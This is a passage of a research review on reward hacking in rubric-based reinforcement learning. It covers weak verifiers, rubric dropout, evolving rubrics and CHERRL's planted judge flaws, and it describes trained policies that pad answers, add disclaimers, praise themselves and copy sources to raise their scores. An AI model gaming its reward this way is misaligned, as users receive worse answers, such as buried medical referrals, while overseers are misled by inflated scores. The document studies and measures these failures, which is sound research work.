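The experts' labels confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weakest grader, but they don't show that the panel is better than gpt-oss-120b. When the panel rejects something that gpt-oss-120b accepted, either could be wrong, so some of the remaining 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes. The comparison also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so it reveals little about how well the panel grades the long answers the policy learned to write.

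Mahmoud and colleagues describe the exploitation rate as a lower bound because it excludes criteria that only two of the three judges reject. In the invented example, a majority rule would also count D and raise the rate from 33% to 56%. But the rate is a lower bound on the verifier's true errors only if the unanimous rejections are correct.

Unanimity among models is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, k judges are worth

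k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.391, the value that Kohli measured, a panel of three is worth about 1.7 votes. The correlation may be different for rubrics.

Shared errors can also hide exploitation. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.4 checked whether a programmer had merged similar software tests. It marked the criterion as met after finding some merged tests, but overlooked other repetitive ones. If the panel makes the same mistake as the training verifier, the exploitation rate doesn't include it. So the true rate could be higher or lower than the reported one.

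### Judging the answers without the rubric

The second test uses the same strong judges but removes the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Excluding ties, this reversal occurred on 304 of 432 prompts.

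The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The overall rating fell with both verifiers, but less with the strong one. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

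The judges without a rubric still had detailed instructions to count false claims and to score an answer that listed many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they also favor the untrained model.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, show how much such instructions can matter. They trained the same starting model on the same medical prompts, with a different verifier. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, the policy trained on the standard rubric reward beat the starting model in only 3.1% of comparisons. They also trained policies on several modified rewards and judged some of those policies with a second set of instructions. One of them, whose answers were almost three times as long as the starting model's, won 20.7% of comparisons under the first set and 88.6% under the second. They didn't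 judge the standard-reward policy with the second set, so it's unclear whether it would still have lost.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives better evidence that the medical answers got worse. It trained Qwen3-4B three times on a weighted sum of criteria. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each prompt, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer refers an emergency clearly. The same grader model scored both sets, so the difference comes from the criteria. When told "My baby has a fever," one trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in a long text.

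The reversal is less certain outside medicine. In the same study, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of medical comparisons. In science, one preferred it in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. In creative writing, both strongly preferred the trained model.

### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to avoid something, such as false statements or invented details, had 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable because it's easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong.

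During training, satisfaction of the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any medical answer, had the largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

This evidence is correlational because none of the four runs changed the balance of the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt with itself at different checkpoints, which controls for differences in difficulty between prompts. In this comparison, presence satisfaction correlated with answer length (0.53) and with the number of incorrect claims (0.20), but any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Presence satisfaction had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong (−0.01), so the longer answers may contain more errors simply because they contain more claims.

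HealthBench is a partial comparison, since its absence criteria have 22.5% of the weight. The judges' preferences reversed on 33% of untied prompts there, instead of 70%. This fits the explanation, but HealthBench also has different prompts and rubrics, and the policy never trained on it.

If the imbalance were the main cause, giving absence criteria more weight should help. Ryu and colleagues tested this and two other fixes. The win rates below are against the untrained model, whose answers averaged 2,432 characters.

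| Reward | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench | Characters, RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria against padding and errors | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

In the last repair, a grader splits the answer into sentences and finds the share P that are both correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. The reward is the harmonic mean of P and the rubric score C, or 2PC/(P + C). An answer with C = 0.40 and P = 0.20 gets a reward of 0.27, while one with C = 0.35 and P = 0.50 gets 0.41, although the standard reward would rank the first answer higher.

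The medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, so a long answer that fails one criterion against padding can make up the loss by meeting others. The harmonic mean limits this compensation, which suggests that the rule for combining scores is part of the problem. However, the last repair also adds a check on every sentence, and the judges' instructions emphasized accuracy and conciseness, which are close to what P measures.

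*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to isolating the rule, because it changed how the criteria were combined without changing their wording. The untrained model scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria.

| Change to the standard rubric reward | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |
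| Different weights | 25.3 |
| Half the maximum answer length | 27.1 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and a single overall score recovered slightly more. Changing the weights or limiting the length made almost no difference, even though the limit made answers 42% shorter. Grouping and overall scoring changed the judge's task as well as the rule, because the judge gave one verdict per group or per list. Most of the loss remained after either change, and in science the same two changes recovered at most 3.2 points.

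The researchers saw the incentive before training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the criteria were grouped, naming the item no longer raised the reward.

The rubrics in these experiments leave out important failures, but that is only part of the problem. Adding a criterion for those failures does little good if high scores on other criteria can make up for a low score on the new one.

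### The self-internalization gap

Running three leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. As a cheaper check, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. Then they measure how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

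Δ = average of [ℓ(y | x) − ℓ(y | x, C)]

Here x is the prompt, C is the rubric, y is an answer written with the rubric in view, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is negative on average, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

This is useful only if the answers written with the rubric score well on it, and they did. In medicine, even the untrained policy scored 75% when it could see the rubric, about twice what any weak-verifier medical checkpoint scored without it. Scores with the rubric stayed high during training.

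The gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 in all four runs. Any two curves that both rise will correlate, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, while the training reward kept rising to the end. Answer length doesn't explain the result, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

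Using the gap for early stopping had a modest benefit. Across three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the best gap value scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint on panel reward, while the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored between 0.45 and 1.81 points below it.

Developers also can't use the gap to find what the rubric omits, because its target is answers written with the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept improving to the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. Developers can use the gap as a warning that the policy has stopped learning what the rubric rewards, but they need other tests to find the exploited stage.

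Much of the same team later turned this idea into a training method that uses no verifier. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) give the rubric to a frozen copy of the starting model and train the policy, which doesn't see the rubric, to match the copy's next-token probabilities. On average, medical rubric scores rose by 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and science scores rose by 4.9, compared with 4.5.

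With Qwen2.5-7B, the method's best answers were about half as long as GRPO's, so a high rubric score doesn't require all the length that GRPO added. The frozen copy may also have kept the policy closer to its original style, so this comparison doesn't show whether the verifier, the sum or the training algorithm caused the extra length.

### Rubric Dropout

Another way to test the role of a fixed rubric is to vary it during training. Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random share f of each rubric's criteria at each training step but keeps at least three. All answers to the same prompt lose the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

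GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge for Qwen3 models trained on RubricHub. Every 20 steps, both judges scored the policy on benchmarks outside the training data. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

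The reference scores below are averages over steps 400 to 600, after the peak:

| Policy size | Medicine: none | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: none | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout barely affected the peak scores. It mainly reduced the decline afterward, and for the 8-billion-parameter policies this advantage lasted through two passes over the data. Raising the dropout rate to 60%, the only higher rate tested, lowered the medical score to 27.7, slightly below the run without dropout. At that rate, the remaining criteria may cover too little of what makes a good answer.

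Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout makes rewards noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 10 points of rubric weight because of one heavy criterion, and another has the same lead from ten criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the first and 1.6 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce the broadly better answer more steadily.

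By the same reasoning, dropout should do little against an exploit that earns credit on many criteria at once, such as listing every relevant topic, which may be why most of the over-crediting remained. In the 8-billion-parameter medical runs, 50% dropout reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and the reference judge rejected only from 40.4% to 37.2%. In science, the share fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger verifier kept the two rewards close without any change to the rubric. Their policies and benchmarks were different, but the comparison suggests that replacing a weak verifier matters more than varying its rubric.

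Similar criteria can also weaken the effect of dropout. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues' Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. They report reference scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout, across both domains and all three sizes.

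Most of these results come from single training runs. In the one setting with repeated runs, medicine with a 4-billion-parameter model, the two runs with 50% ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1. The 3-point gain in the table comes from the first run, and the second did no better than the run without dropout. The reported 2.8-point advantage of Block Dropout over ordinary dropout in this setting comes from the later runs, which scored 25.9 and 23.1. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2 compared with 25.1. Differences of one to three points in medicine could therefore be chance. The science gains of 6 to 7 points at the largest size are more convincing, but they also need repeated runs.

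## Models that write the rubric

Language models wrote most of the rubrics in the experiments above, and even a perfect verifier can't make up for what a rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a rubric writer can fail. It can omit a criterion. If a rubric checks only the name of France's capital, an answer that says Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, even though the verifier made no mistake. It can also leave a criterion underspecified. If a criterion asks for a definition of convergence without saying what a correct one contains, a wrong definition can pass. Both stages share the fault in this case, because a verifier that knew the definition would have rejected the answer.

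### Judging a rubric by its effect on the next stage

No answer key exists for rubrics, so Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, sort them by what they do to a judge. The judge reads a prompt and two answers and gives each answer a probability of being the better one. For prompts where the better answer is known, they compute the judge's margin:

m = ln p(right choice) − ln p(wrong choice)

They compute the margin once without a rubric and once with each of 16 rubrics written by the same model. A rubric is helpful if it raises the margin and the result is positive, and misleading if it lowers the margin and the result is negative. Suppose the judge gives the right choice a probability of 60% without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises this to 80% (1.39) is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% (−0.85) is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% (0.20) is neither, because the judge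 still chooses correctly.

This is a small swap test in which only the rubric changes. The label holds only for the judge used in the test, because a sound rubric would be labeled misleading if that judge misapplied it. Similarly, correct repairs to Nushi and colleagues' captioning system sometimes made captions worse.

In a separate experiment, Kawabata and Sugawara measured how much rubric quality matters. They used two 8-billion-parameter judges and a benchmark in which the worse answer is written more attractively. GPT-5 rated five rubrics for each example, and they tested the judges on 300 examples that had at least one high-rated and one low-rated rubric.

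| Rubric given to the judge | Accuracy, Tulu 3 judge | Accuracy, Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High-rated | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low-rated | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Using a bad rubric was about 11 points worse than using no rubric. Part of this effect comes from how the rubrics were rated, because GPT-5 rated them partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one.

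C2 trains the writer to produce helpful rubrics and the judge to ignore misleading ones. When the share of low-rated rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the C2 judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. Removing the writer's training lowered the Qwen3 version's results by 1.5 points on average, and removing the judge's ability to reject rubrics lowered them by 2.3. Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that selective trust matters more than better rubrics, but the 0.8-point difference is weak evidence.

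A larger writer made much more difference to the weaker judge. The Tulu 3 judge averaged 52.8% accuracy on four benchmarks with rubrics from its own base model, and 70.4% with rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But the gain may not reflect better criteria, because the writer sees both answers before it writes the rubric. A strong writer can work out which answer is better and write a rubric that favors it.

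### General, closed-book and search-based rubrics

These tests used fixed answers, which no policy had optimized. *DR Tulu* tested rubric writers by training a policy on their rubrics. The policy is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a report with citations. The first run used a general rubric, with which the judge gave every report one score for qualities such as comprehensiveness and accuracy. The second used closed-book rubrics, which a model wrote for each question without retrieved documents. In the third, the rubric writer was first given documents found by searching for the question.

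*DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei et al., 2026) repeated part of this comparison and added rubrics built from an evidence tree. A model starts from a topic instead of a question, splits the topic into narrower questions, finds documents that answer them, and repeats this up to three levels deep. It then writes both the research question and the criteria from the same tree. Within each study, the runs used the same training questions. The scores are averages over four benchmarks for DR Tulu and three for DeepRubric, so they can only be compared within a column.

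| Rubrics | DR Tulu, 500 steps | DeepRubric, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.7 | 60.8 |
| General | 54.8 | – |
| Closed-book | 55.6 | 64.8 |
| Search-based | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Evidence tree | – | 67.1 |

Search-based rubrics did 1.1 points better than closed-book ones in one study and 1.5 points worse in the other. With only one reported run per setting, these results don't show whether a model writes better rubrics when it can search.

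The DR Tulu averages also depend heavily on one benchmark of scientific literature questions, the kind these runs trained on. On the other three benchmarks, which are outside the training domain, the average fell from 48.5 before training to 46.2 with the general rubric, 46.3 with closed-book rubrics and 48.0 with search-based ones.

The evidence tree has an advantage it wouldn't have on real users' questions. The question was written from the tree, so the tree's criteria match what the question was meant to cover, while the other rubric writers have to infer this.

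Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics without training. They took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. The same judge then scored both versions of each report. It failed to score the original higher in 99 cases with search-based rubrics and in 46 with evidence-tree rubrics. Since only the rubric changed, a better rubric writer could have prevented at least 53 of the 99 failures. The remaining 46 could be due to the writer or the judge. This is the clearest separation of the two stages in these studies, though the errors were inserted at random rather than found by a policy.

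### Rubrics that evolve with the policy

In its main run, DR Tulu kept the search-based criteria throughout and added new ones as the policy changed. At each step, GPT-4.1 read the policy's eight reports on a question, the searches behind them and the existing criteria. It then proposed criteria that separated the better reports from the worse ones, including negative criteria that penalized bad habits. GPT-4.1-mini scored the reports. DR Tulu dropped criteria on which all eight reports scored the same, and kept at most five of the added criteria, those with the largest spread in scores.

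Without the evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. *DR Tulu* also replaced both GPT models, the writer and the judge, with Qwen3-8B, which lowered the average after 1,000 steps from 59.6 to 58.3. That experiment can't separate their effects. The new writer also had less to read, because it received only the final reports and not the searches.

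The paper describes two bad behaviors that the new criteria can catch. One is copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score. The other is writing Python code instead of a requested survey paper, which some outputs did in a small demonstration that trained a model on a single request, starting from a single criterion. The evolving rubric added criteria against code, and the code became less common than in a run with the fixed rubric.

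This demonstration is weak evidence of reward hacking. The fixed criterion was whether the survey mentioned a particular paper, so code earned nothing by itself. The Qwen base model already tended to write code, and the fixed rubric did not discourage it. Showing that the policy exploited this omission would require evidence that outputs with code scored higher than those without it.

### How a policy can influence its own criteria

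A rubric-writing model that reads the policy's outputs may wrongly treat a habit in them as a strength and add a criterion that rewards it. Training then makes the habit more common in the outputs the rubric-writing model reads, even if the policy does no planning.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) describes a method that lets a policy influence the rubric used to score it. At each training step, a model compares outputs from the current policy with outputs from either the starting model or the policy one step earlier. It turns the differences into new criteria and adds them to a human-written rubric, which is then used to score the policy's outputs. The instructions require the model to base every new criterion on one of the two outputs and forbid it to add criteria from its own knowledge.

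In one published example, a user wants an economical way to synthesize a chemical. The human rubric has 14 criteria with positive weights, worth 51 points in total. The comparison adds 13 more, worth 43 points, so nearly half of the available credit comes from criteria based on model outputs. Several of the added criteria seem sensible, and one rewards conciseness. But others reward a purification strategy, a cost analysis and advice on scaling up, each of which a policy can supply by adding a section. Another largely repeats a human criterion, so the same content earns credit twice.

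Rezaei and colleagues motivate their method by proving that the error in the training signal is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding missing criteria therefore tightens the bound, but the proof assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight. A criterion that rewards a useless habit breaks this assumption and can increase the error.

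Such a writer also has trouble detecting an exploit that has spread to every output, because there is no difference to describe. Comparing the policy with the starting model avoids this problem if the starting model lacked the exploit, but comparing it with the previous step doesn't.

Researchers have warned that a policy could influence the rubric used to score it, but these studies have not measured that influence. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the policy writes its own rubric before answering. The paper warns that the policy could write only a few trivial criteria, so the policy's reward also includes a score on a separate reference rubric. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the rubric writer receives only the question, but it trains jointly with the policy, so the policy's outputs may still influence it.

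A direct way to measure whether a policy influences its own grading criteria is to score the same outputs with two rubrics. The rubric-writing model would produce one after reading those outputs and the other after reading a different policy's outputs for the same prompts. If the policy is influencing the criteria, its score on the first rubric should rise relative to its score on the second during training.

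### Does updating the rubric stop reward hacking?

*DR Tulu* argues that fixed rubrics can only slow reward hacking. Several studies find that updated rubrics produce better policies. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), training with updated rubrics gave an average benchmark score 2.0 points higher than training with fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 2.9 points higher than with fixed rubrics from Qwen3-8B. But a policy can score higher on benchmarks and still exploit its reward.

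Rezaei and colleagues kept GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier and changed only the source of the criteria. The table gives the trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval, with and without the benchmark's length correction.

| Source of criteria | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Language model, before training | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| People | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| People, plus criteria from single outputs of the starting model | 48.1% | 29.4% |
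| People, plus comparisons with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| People, plus comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Criteria written by people beat those written by a model by 7 points, but the advantage disappears after correcting for answer length. Updating the criteria during training raised the corrected score by 2 to 4 points over the human rubric alone, which is evidence of real improvement. But the correction also removes most of the 24- to 25-point gain over the untrained model, so the updated rubrics evidently did not remove the incentive to write longer answers. About 8% of the changes to the rubrics concerned gaming or a more holistic evaluation, but the rubric writer was told to look for reward hacking, so the figure doesn't measure how much occurred.

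DR Tulu has similar gaps. A policy that skipped the initial imitation phase earned the highest training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks. The paper suggests several causes, including exploitation of GPT-4.1-mini's preferences, but doesn't test them. In the main run, the developers turned off a separate citation reward after step 650, then turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped despite the evolving rubrics. The judge that applied those rubrics received only the question, the answer and one criterion, so it could not check a citation against its source.

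New criteria can also give a weak verifier more chances to err. DR Tulu's instructions for the initial rubrics call for criteria that combine several requirements. Mahmoud and colleagues' verifiers often checked only part of such criteria. DR Tulu's judge can give half credit, which may reduce the effect of such errors.

Fixed rubrics can also do nearly as well. On three benchmarks, DeepRubric averaged 68.3 after 140 steps, while DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after 1,900 steps and 69.8 at the end of training, after 4,000. DeepRubric stopped improving after about one pass through its 9,000 questions, whereas DR Tulu's gains leveled off after more than 14 passes. This fits the idea that fixed rubrics stop producing gains as training continues, but the two projects also used different questions, judges and starting points.

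Another option is to look for exploits before training. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' method, an attacker model writes an answer that passes every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric until the answer loses credit. The same verifier picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time with the revised rubrics and 70.1% with the originals. It reached 72.8% when the revisions used constructed answers that weren't designed to attack the rubric. Because the attacks don't depend on the policy, the policy can't influence the criteria, but the policy may find exploits that the attacker missed.

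An ordinary fixed rubric may be enough when optimization pressure is light. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) had a model write one rubric for each of 18 tasks, then used that rubric to choose among five answers. On the 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest, the rubric never selected a dishonest one. With so few tasks, the true failure rate could still be around 20%. Choosing among five answers also applies far less optimization pressure than a long training run.

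Researchers could test updated rubrics more directly by tracking a training judge's scores alongside a reference judge's, as Yang and colleagues did for Rubric Dropout. Yang's team also tracked the reward on the full rubric to check that Rubric Dropout wasn't merely slowing training. If the rubric evolves, both judges would need a fixed set of criteria that the policy couldn't influence. Otherwise, a rising score could mean either that the answers had improved or that the criteria had changed to match them.

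## Judges with a known flaw added on purpose

In most of the cases above, researchers inferred the exploited stage from indirect evidence, and a second explanation often fit as well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem with CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers add the flaw themselves. A rubric judge scores each output from 0 to 1. A separate bonus judge looks for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, and raises the reward when it finds it:

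R = S + α · b

Here S is the rubric judge's score, b is 1 if the bonus judge detects the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus. The main experiments use α = 0.5, so an answer that scores 0.4 and praises itself receives 0.9, more than one that scores 0.8 without praising itself.

CHERRL's developers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They tested four features:

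- **Lexical:** particular words, such as "empower" in one dataset and the closing phrase "feel free" in the other.
- **Tone:** blessings and polite or reassuring closings.
- **Self-praise:** statements that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.
- **Format:** a fixed three-part structure.

They ran each feature separately on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with checkable constraints, which makes eight runs.

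### When hacking starts

Removing the bonus from the reward leaves S, so the researchers can run an exact swap test at every training step. The average difference between R and S is α times the share of outputs that receive the bonus. At α = 0.5, an average difference of 0.10 means 20% of outputs receive it.

The onset of hacking is the first step at which the gap is large enough and the feature is common enough among outputs with a total reward of 0.99 or more. The researchers use a text-matching rule to find the feature in these outputs, and they smooth both measures over five steps. They compute an onset for each of the 12 pairs of a minimum gap (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) and a minimum frequency (15, 20, 25 or 30%). The most common result is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest results form an interval around it.

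The second condition is easier to meet than it looks because an output that earns the bonus needs a rubric score of only 0.49 to enter the high-reward group, while any other output needs 0.99. Neither condition requires S to have stopped rising, so the onset marks when the feature becomes common, which may not be when answers start to get worse.

| Dataset | Feature | Reference onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
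|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The other two policies, trained with the tone bonus on VerInstruct and the format bonus on HealthBench, did not learn to exploit their bonuses. The researchers think the rewarded features were too rare in those settings for the policies to discover. The tone bonus was available on every prompt in both datasets, but only the policy trained on HealthBench's medical questions learned to exploit it. An audit of the judge alone would not have predicted this difference, because it depends on what the policy already tends to write for each kind of prompt.

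### Discoverability

CHERRL's developers use "discoverability" to mean how easily a policy finds a flaw, and measure it by the onset. They propose that a policy finds a flaw sooner if the rewarded feature tends to occur in good answers early in training. To test this, they compute an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, counting an output as successful if S is above 0.5.

As an invented example, suppose half of 1,000 early outputs succeed, and self-praise appears in 25 of the 500 successes and 45 of the 500 failures. The odds of self-praise are 25/475, or 0.053, among the successes and 45/455, or 0.099, among the failures. The odds ratio is therefore 0.53, the value measured for self-praise on VerInstruct. A ratio above 1 would mean the feature is more common in successful outputs.

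In each dataset, the three onsets come in the predicted order, with the highest odds ratio first. Chance alone would produce both orders one time in 36. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because self-praise comes last in both datasets, possibly for the same reason. The two early features on HealthBench are also much alike, since "feel free to ask" is a polite closing.

The relationship does not hold up well across datasets. The researchers repeated two of the settings with different bonuses and computed the odds ratio from the first 30 steps alone.

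| α | VerInstruct format: onset | Odds ratio, 60 steps | Odds ratio, 30 steps | HealthBench lexical: onset | Odds ratio, 60 steps | Odds ratio, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 133 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 70 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The CHERRL paper concludes that, at every α, features with lower odds ratios take longer to discover. But in five of the six comparisons here, the format has the higher odds ratio and takes much longer to discover. Only the combination from the main analysis, α = 0.5 and 60 steps, gives the predicted order.

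An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common the feature is. If self-praise appeared in 0.05% of successes and 0.094% of failures, the ratio would still be 0.53, but the policy would have about a hundredth as many examples to learn from. The researchers also attribute the lack of hacking in the two runs without it to rarity, and they omit those runs from their comparison of odds ratios.

A rough calculation suggests that the odds ratio explains only part of the late onset of self-praise. In the invented example, 36% of self-praising outputs succeed, compared with 51% of the others. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, self-praise loses 0.15 on average and earns 0.5, a net gain of 0.35. An equally common feature with an odds ratio of 1.09, like the lexical one on VerInstruct, would have a net gain of 0.52. Reflection's equation then predicts that self-praise should take about 1.5 times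 as long to spread from the same starting share. In the experiment it took about four times as long, 478 steps against 116. A lower starting share could explain the rest of the delay. This fits a remark in the CHERRL paper's appendix that the rewarded words already appeared in VerInstruct outputs before the policy began to exploit them.

In Soubki and colleagues' simulation, an unrewarded trait spread when it was positively correlated with an answer's quality and declined when the correlation was negative. This supports the mechanism CHERRL's developers propose. In CHERRL, however, the bonus is large enough to outweigh a negative correlation, so policies eventually learned self-praise.

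### Exploitability

The second property, exploitability, is how fast the policy increases its use of a flaw after finding it. In five of the six hacked runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the run with the format feature on VerInstruct. To find out why, the researchers instructed the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times and used the bonus judge to check the results. The model succeeded 100% of the time with the lexical feature, 98.7% with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with format. They conclude that a feature that is hard to produce spreads slowly.

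This is plausible, but it depends on a single run, since format was the only difficult feature and the policy exploited it on only one dataset. A success rate of 66% also doesn't obviously explain why the feature took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence.

The experiments with different bonuses suggest another possibility, that the bonus may not have driven the format's spread. The lexical feature on HealthBench reached 20% prevalence at step 139 with α = 0.3, step 93 with 0.5 and step 80 with 1.0, so it spread sooner with a larger bonus. The format reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at about step 311 in all three runs. The researchers see this as evidence that difficulty limits the speed, but if the bonus was driving the spread, more than tripling it should have had some effect. GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the effect of a larger bonus, but the effect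 was still visible in the lexical runs.

The format may have spread for another reason, such as three-part answers scoring well with the rubric judge. The researchers also trained a policy on VerInstruct without any bonus, so they could test this by counting three-part answers in that run. If the format spread there at the same rate, the bonus judge was not the exploited stage, despite its planted flaw.

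The onset for format moved from step 316 to step 262 as the bonus grew. If the thresholds were the same for every α, arithmetic could explain some of this shift, because a gap of 0.08 requires 27% of outputs to receive a bonus of 0.3 but only 8% to receive a bonus of 1.

A flaw that takes a long time to find can still do the most harm. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, VerInstruct policies scored 33.3 when trained without a bonus, 27.3 with either the lexical or the format bonus, and 23.7 with the self-praise bonus. The HealthBench scores were 47.4 without a bonus, 44.4 with the lexical bonus, 43.2 with tone and 36.1 with self-praise. A developer who stopped either self-praise run at step 400 would have seen little sign of the problem.

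The Arena-Hard benchmark would not have revealed the problem either. The self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same patterns.

### One judge for every prompt

Each of CHERRL's policies trained on one kind of task, while developers usually train on many at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

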